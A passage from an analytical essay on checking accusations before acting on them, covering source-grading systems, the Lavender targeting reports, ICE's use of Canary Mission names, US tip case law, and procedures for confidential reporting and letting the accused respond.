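Reviewers can correct software when they have information it lacks. A technical fault once made the screening tool in Allegheny County show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. This is good evidence for human review, but the error was in the score, not the caller's report. If the caller had lied, the screeners and the software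 would both have started with the same false information.

### Grading the source and the information

Western militaries and many police forces try to help reviewers by grading each report before others use it. British naval intelligence developed the best-known system, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. Each report gets a letter rating for its source and a number rating for its information.

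| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently. Daniel's accurate tips about shoplifters might earn him a B, but the police know nothing about the rifles, so his report should be graded B6. Grading this way avoids the algorithms' mistake of applying his good record to a new accusation.

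Graders rarely judge a source's reliability separately from the accuracy of its information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, cites a US Army field exercise in which 87 percent of the grades were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 percent. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' accuracy grade about half the time, and a flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

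Samet then tested 37 army captains who had nearly finished their intelligence training. They judged which report in each of 100 graded pairs was more likely to be true and translated the grades into probabilities, then repeated both tasks two weeks later. Only about a quarter of them treated the two grades as independent. Each captain was fairly consistent, but they differed widely on what probability a grade stood for, so a grade could change meaning when one officer passed it to another. Samet had excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so the results may make the grading system look more reliable than it is. He suggested replacing both grades with a single number for how likely the report is to be true.

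In later experiments with intelligence analysts, each analyst's judgement of a report varied more when the grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1. A separate grade for the information matters most in these cases.

British police now use a different scale that records whether the source knows the information directly or heard it from someone else. An analyst using it would have had to mark Daniel's story about the rifles as second-hand. Grading each claim separately would also help. The police could then mark the van as confirmed and the rifles as unknown, instead of giving one grade to a report that is partly true.

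### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then let officers rely on the system's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, and sources said the main check was that the target was a man.

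At about 20 seconds per name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that the target was male could catch only the women among those 3,700.

The 10 percent figure also depends on whom the army counted as a militant. One source told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, civilians would have made up more than 10 percent of the list.

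The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In 2024 Human Rights Watch drew attention to a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the army first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology.

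The presentation makes the army's denial about AI hard to accept, but it does not show how carefully officers reviewed the results. The public has only the anonymous officers' accounts of that review and the army's contradiction of them. Several officers gave similar accounts, which makes them somewhat more credible, but the practices they described may have varied between units or changed later.

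Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether informants' reports feed into Lavender. Unit 8200's commander wrote a book about a similar "target machine" and listed signs of suspicion such as being in a chat group with a suspected militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Those signs are surveillance data, but a database that cross-references intelligence sources could also include human sources.

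An informant's lie could also raise suspicion of people the informant never accused. The method in the presentation starts with people the army already suspects and searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. If a lie put one man among the suspects, the software could learn from his contacts and habits, and his friends' scores might rise. An officer reviewing one of those friends would find no accusation to question.

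### The Canary Mission names

The evidence about a review process in the United States is much better, because the officials who ran it testified in court. Canary Mission is an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the US, Israel and Jews on American campuses. In March 2025 Peter Hatch, the head of intelligence at ICE's investigative branch, received a list of student protesters to investigate. Lybrand reports in *Pro-Israel website was used to find names of student protesters to investigate* that more than 75 percent of the names came from Canary Mission, whose list contained over 5,000 people. ICE moved analysts from counterterrorism and cybercrime to work through the names.

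Hatch testified that the analysts did not take the website at face value and did their own research. They eventually wrote between 100 and 200 reports, according to The Hill's *Student protesters selected for investigation drawn from pro-Israel website*. The review therefore filtered out at least 96 percent of the names. But the analysts were looking for protest activity and statements about Israel or terrorism, and they left others to decide whether what they found amounted to support for terrorism.

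The others did little more checking. Andre Watson, the ICE official who signed the letters referring protesters to the State Department, testified that he referred every case in which he received a report, according to the Knight Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends With Court's Ruling to Come*. John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, relied only on ICE's letters and reports when he recommended that Secretary of State Marco Rubio declare Mahmoud Khalil, a protest leader at Columbia University, deportable. In the case of Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University researcher, the department found no further public evidence of antisemitic conduct and deferred to ICE.

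Extra reviewers help only if they check each report themselves. If four reviewers each independently catch half of the false reports, about 6 percent get past all four. If the last three rely on the first reviewer's judgment, 50 percent get through.

Close review did not prevent the arrest of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student who had co-written an article in the student newspaper calling on Tufts to cut its financial ties to Israel. A State Department official wrote in a memo that ICE had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity by her or of any public statement supporting terrorism. But the rules the department applied did not require such evidence, and the memo said the department could still revoke her visa at its discretion. Armstrong approved the revocation the same day, and agents arrested Öztürk four days later.

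Much of the information about the students was true. Öztürk, for example, had written the article. The court made no finding on whether Canary Mission's profiles were accurate. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers detect lies, but stronger evidence of what happens to a hostile accusation when senior officials want arrests. The Knight Institute, which represents the professors who sued, says in *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* that the reports repeated unvetted allegations.

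On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting a few non-citizens for their speech to frighten others into silence. He called the government's witnesses, including reviewers, decent, credible professionals whose superiors had used them to reach conclusions decided in advance.

In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The appeals court suspended the part of his order that would have let members of the organisations that sued quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The government filed its latest brief on 29 October, and the court has yet to set a date for oral argument. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*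 that Judge Noël Wise also ruled against deporting foreign students for their speech, in a separate case won by Stanford University's student newspaper.

### What the law requires before anyone acts

US courts have long considered whether police may act on an anonymous accusation alone. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the search was unlawful. The caller's description helped police identify the right person, but it did not show that the caller knew about a hidden weapon. By the same reasoning, a white van outside Marek's shop does not corroborate the claim about rifles.

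An earlier case is less helpful to Marek. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), police stopped a woman after an anonymous caller correctly predicted when she would leave home, in which car and for which motel. The Court allowed the stop because someone who knows a person's plans may also know about their crimes. Daniel predicted that a van would come on Tuesday nights, but anyone who worked on the street could have predicted that.

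In *Navarette v. California* (2014), a caller to the emergency number said that a pickup truck had just run her off the road. Police found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop 5–4. The majority stressed that she was reporting something she had just experienced, and that a caller to a traceable emergency line has reason to fear punishment for lying. An anonymous web form doesn't ensure that a report is recent and firsthand, or that the sender can be traced.

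These three cases concern brief stops in public places. Police need stronger grounds, and usually a warrant, to search a shop. But the main penalty for an unlawful search is that prosecutors may not use what the police found. That rule protected J.L., who had a gun, better than it would protect Marek, who had only paint and whom nobody will prosecute.

The laws of war require attackers to check their targets but set no fixed standard of proof. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the duty to verify is widely accepted as binding on all states. Since 2023, the US military's legal manual has also directed commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless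 the available information indicates otherwise.

Neither rule forbids a strike based on a single report, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. But if officers have several hours before a strike, it is hard to argue that 20 seconds of checking was all they could do. Human Rights Watch objects more broadly that scoring a whole population for suspicion undermines the presumption that people are civilians.

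European law focuses on whether a person or software makes a decision. The EU's data protection regulation generally bars software from making decisions alone if they would seriously affect a person, with exceptions that require safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore cannot always avoid these rules by having someone approve a score.

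These limits would matter most where reviewers have no real power to disagree. Laperruque cites a US congressman's account of an ICE face-recognition app. According to the congressman, officials treat a match as definitive, and an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. But European law would not necessarily have protected Marek. If an official had read Daniel's original report, believed his lie and ordered the search, a human would still have made the decision.

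### Confidential instead of anonymous reports

Agencies can make accusations easier to check by requiring the reporter's name while hiding it from the accused. Since September 2023, the Texas child-abuse hotline has refused reports from callers who will not identify themselves. The state keeps callers' names confidential, and staff tell anyone who refuses to give a name that they can go to the police. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025. Supporters argued that abusive former partners and angry landlords were using anonymous calls to harass parents.

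Going by the 2008 Canadian figures, a ban that stopped all anonymous reports would spare at least 23 families an investigation based on a lie for every 100 investigations that begin with such a report. It would also leave 22 cases of maltreatment undiscovered, unless someone else reported them. If half of the honest callers gave their names instead, that number would fall to 11. If some liars gave their names too, the ban would spare fewer families.

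There is little evidence yet on how the Texas rule has affected children. A fall in investigations of anonymous reports would follow from the rule itself, so it would not show that the rule worked. Researchers would need to find out how many callers gave their names when asked, how many went to the police, and whether more children were seriously harmed after the hotline turned a caller away.

If people trust the office to keep their names secret, the rule gives the reviewer someone to question.

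### When there is time to check

Strict rules stop authorities from acting on some true warnings. In *Florida v. J.L.*, for example, the young man reported to have a gun did have one. Defenders of quick action add that nobody can interview witnesses while a gunman is walking into a school. But an authority does not have to ignore a report while it waits for confirmation, so whether it should wait depends on how likely the harm is to happen during the check.

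Keep *p*, *B* and *H* from the earlier rule for acting on a report: the chance that it is true, and the harms of ignoring a true report and of acting on a false one. Let *u* be the chance that the harm happens during the check, and *c* the share of false reports that the check exposes. If the check never dismisses a true report, checking first is better than acting at once when

*puB* < (1 − *p*)*cH*

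If an accusation has a 13 percent chance of being true, and missing a true one is nine times as bad as acting on a false one, then acting at once is better than doing nothing. But if a check would expose half of the false reports, checking first is better than either, unless a true threat has more than about a 37 percent chance of causing harm during the check. Few tips about stored weapons come near that level of risk, but a report of someone firing in a school corridor does, and the police should go there at once.

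Checks also differ in speed. A drone can confirm a reported checkpoint in minutes, as Israel could have done in Tehran, and officers can follow a suspected drunk driver for a mile, but watching Marek's deliveries would mean waiting until the next Tuesday. Some claims, such as secret membership of an armed group, may involve nothing an outsider can see, and an aerial photograph could not have shown why the guests at Azizabad had gathered.

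When checking a report would take too long, the authority can often protect the possible victims without harming the accused. It can evacuate a building after a bomb threat or post an officer outside a school. These measures disrupt many people's day, and a liar can exploit them, but they don't involve detaining anyone on an unchecked accusation.

### Letting the accused answer

The person accused is often the best source of evidence against a false report, but reporting systems rarely include a step for collecting it. Marek could have explained the van in a few minutes and shown the police his delivery notes. An accused parent or benefit claimant may also have a document or witness that settles the matter.

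Wang and colleagues note that moderators of online communities seldom involve the person reported. They describe an exception at eBay, which once let buyers and sellers submit evidence in turn to a jury of other users. Such procedures tend to seem fairer to people, but they take a lot of work and can end in stalemate. Parties with more control can also abuse it, for instance by showing only the messages that help their case.

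A guilty person who learns of an accusation can hide the weapons or threaten the likely informant. The police could reduce the risk of hidden weapons by asking to see the back room as soon as they tell Marek why they have come. Threats are harder to prevent, because the details of a report can reveal who sent it even without a name.

The Spanish Inquisition had a partial solution. It kept accusers' names secret but let prisoners name their personal enemies, whose testimony the court could then discount, according to Henry Kamen's *The Spanish Inquisition*. Police could likewise ask Marek who might want to harm him, without telling him whether any of those people had reported him. If he named Daniel, they would have a reason to look for other evidence. This would fail if Marek did not know he had an enemy, and a guilty man could name many people to cast doubt on a true report. The police would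 also need to know who sent the tip.

Sometimes the authority cannot ask the person, because a warning would defeat the operation or reveal a secret source. In British immigration cases that rely on secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can challenge that evidence for the person, but generally cannot discuss it with them after seeing it. An advocate for Marek could have pointed out that nobody had seen the rifles, but might never have learned about the paint.

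Shortly before an army bombs a suspected militant's house, it cannot ask him whether he is a militant. It could assign an officer to argue that he is a civilian, and give that officer the original reports, enough time to investigate them and the power to delay the strike.
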